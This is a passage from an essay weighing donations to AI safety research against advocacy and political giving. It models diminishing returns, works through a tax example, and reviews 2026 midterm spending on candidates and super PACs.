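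The essay does not estimate how much research gifts displace, and the $800,000 figure may be far too high. It acknowledges that people who care about catastrophe may do the work better than the staff a company would otherwise have hired.

It also argues that using research to prevent small accidents may delay a stronger response, because visible accidents push companies and governments to act. California's proposals after the 2026 break-ins give this some support. Still, a donor would need to be very confident that an accident would stay small before withholding a safety measure that could prevent it.

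### What the returns model assumes

The argument that advocacy is neglected usually assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of a field's spending does the same amount of good. If a field spends S, the good it does is k × ln(S), where k measures how productive the field is. The value of the next dollar is then

marginal value = k / S

If research gets 97% of the money and advocacy 3%, the next dollar does more good in research only if

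k(research) / 97 > k(advocacy) / 3

This requires research's k to be more than 32 times advocacy's. If both fields had the same budget, an extra dollar would have to do more than 32 times as much good in research as in advocacy.

Most of that 32 comes from the assumed curve. In a more general formula, the value of the next dollar is k / Sᵉ, where a higher e means returns fall faster as spending grows. The table shows how much more productive research would have to be at equal budgets, for both the 97 to 3 split and the updated 92 to 8 split.

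| Returns as spending grows | e | Research must be better by, at 97 to 3 | At 92 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | −0.5 | 0.18 times | 0.29 times |
| Stay constant | 0 | 1 time | 1 time |
| Fall slowly | 0.5 | 5.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Fall logarithmically | 1 | 32 times | 11.5 times |
| Fall quickly | 2 | 1,045 times | 132 times |

If returns rise with spending and research gets $97 for every $3 spent on advocacy, an extra dollar does more good in research, even if research would be only a fifth as productive as advocacy at equal budgets. Rising returns are plausible for lobbying at a small scale. Two lobbyists may be unable to follow a bill through both chambers of Congress, while ten could do that and build relationships with the committees that matter. A small gift to a field below that size might achieve almost nothing.

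Nobody has data that would show which row is right. Dickens uses the logarithmic assumption in a different comparison, between AI safety and work on how AI will affect animals, but writes only that cost-effectiveness "maybe" falls in proportion to the amount invested.

The result also depends on what counts as the field. The 3% excludes the parents' groups, unions and governors who helped defeat the moratorium, and the 97% may not fully count companies' own safety research. Funders may have spent little on advocacy because of tax rules or habit, but if they had good evidence that it rarely works, its k is low and the low spending is justified.

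### The tax calculation

In the United States, a gift to a research charity costs the donor less than an equal gift to a lobbying group. *Stop donating to AI safety research* works through the example of a donor with an adjusted gross income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3) in 2026:

- The first 0.5% of income given to charity, or $25,000, earns no deduction.
- The other $975,000 is deductible at a maximum rate of 35%, which saves $341,250 in federal tax.
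- The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750.

For the same personal cost as giving $1,000,000 to the charity, the donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group. The lobbying group must therefore do about 1.52 times as much good per dollar to match the charity. With logarithmic returns and a 97 to 3 split, this lowers the advantage research needs from 32 times to 21 times.

The penalty varies by donor. If state tax relief saved this donor another $100,000, the lobbying group would have to do 1.79 times as much good per dollar. Someone who earns $3 million and gives only $15,000 gets no federal deduction, so both kinds of gift cost the same. Gifts of shares need a separate calculation, which matters for AI company employees whose wealth is mostly in shares.

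### Are political gifts five times better?

Some donors think that gifts to politicians do more good than gifts to lobbying groups. In October 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, wrote in reply to a question titled *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (2025) that some opportunities to give to politicians and political committees "seem 5x as impactful as the best c4s". He gave no calculation, and offered details privately to US permanent residents interested in giving at least $20,000. *Stop donating to AI safety research* repeats the figure, with a warning that its own writer had not verified it.

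One likely public example is Alex Bores's campaign. *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, published the day he announced it, called donating to him one of the best donation opportunities the writer had ever encountered and thanked Stein-Perlman for comments. Anthropic employees gave Bores $186,000 directly, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Unlike super PAC money, direct gifts can pay for whatever the campaign needs, such as staff.

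The gifts to Bores could have been a good bet even though he lost. A better test is whether they could plausibly have done five times as much good per dollar as lobbying. Suppose a good lobbying group spends $50 million per additional law, as in the earlier example of a $2 million campaign that raises a bill's chances by four percentage points. Gifts five times as good would achieve the same benefit for $10 million. If electing Bores was worth as much as one law, the $186,000 in gifts would have had to raise his chance of winning by about 1.9 percentage points.

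That is believable for early donations to a candidate who was far behind, but less so for late ones, because safety super PACs eventually spent $19 million supporting him, about 100 times as much as Anthropic's employees gave him.

Super PAC spending in general elections looks much worse. Winning an additional seat would cost roughly $74 million, based on an estimate for the South Carolina Senate race. At that cost, a new senator would have to be worth more than seven laws for the spending to do five times as much good per dollar as lobbying.

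The apparent value of political money changed quickly during 2026. By April, industry groups had won nearly all the primaries they spent money on, according to Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026). In November, party mattered more than AI money in the close races. Representative Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, received $146,751 directly from AI companies and executives, according to Citation Needed, but lost his seat.

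Safety money also became less scarce. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising, but they later outspent it. If returns are logarithmic, a fivefold advantage of an extra dollar of political spending over one of lobbying disappears once political spending grows fivefold while lobbying budgets stay the same.

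The fivefold estimate may still be right for a few early gifts in open primaries, especially if they also signal support to other politicians, as Fortune describes. But the midterms give little reason to apply it to political giving in general.

### The beliefs that decide the answer

The first belief is about how soon AI could become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Dickens thinks that research works best when there is plenty of time, and that there probably isn't. But very short timelines also hurt advocacy. Green-Lowe estimated that even a federal bill introduced with massive support in May 2025 might not have produced working rules until October 2027. If advocates first had to build a mass movement, companies might not change their behaviour until 2030. States can act faster. For example, California's SB 53 took effect 15 months after the veto of SB 1047. Segerie adds that AI may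 automate research before it can build political agreement, which would make human advocates relatively more valuable.

Extra research money does the most good if alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is moderately hard, so that companies would fail on their own but a larger research effort could succeed. If alignment is easy, companies may solve it without donors. If it is extremely hard, research may achieve little unless governments first slow development.

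The effect of advocacy also depends on whether politicians will listen. Segerie counts about 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and claims that the number doubles roughly every five and a half months. That rate would have multiplied the number more than 100 times by mid-2026, but if the handful was four, growth to 40 implies a doubling about once a year. Congress may become more receptive in January, when Democrats take control, but the president can still veto its bills.

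Donors who worry about backfire have reason to lower their estimate of advocacy's value. In the earlier example, a campaign with a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm is worth one-third as much as a campaign with the same chance of doing good and no chance of harm. Technical research can also do harm, because some of it makes models more capable.

Small changes in these beliefs can reverse the decision. Suppose a donor accepts logarithmic returns, the 92 to 8 split, the tax penalty in the example above and a 40% chance that advocacy does harm. An extra dollar then does more good in research if research would be more than about 2.5 times as productive as advocacy at equal budgets, rather than 32 times. If companies would have paid for half of the research anyway, the threshold doubles to about five.
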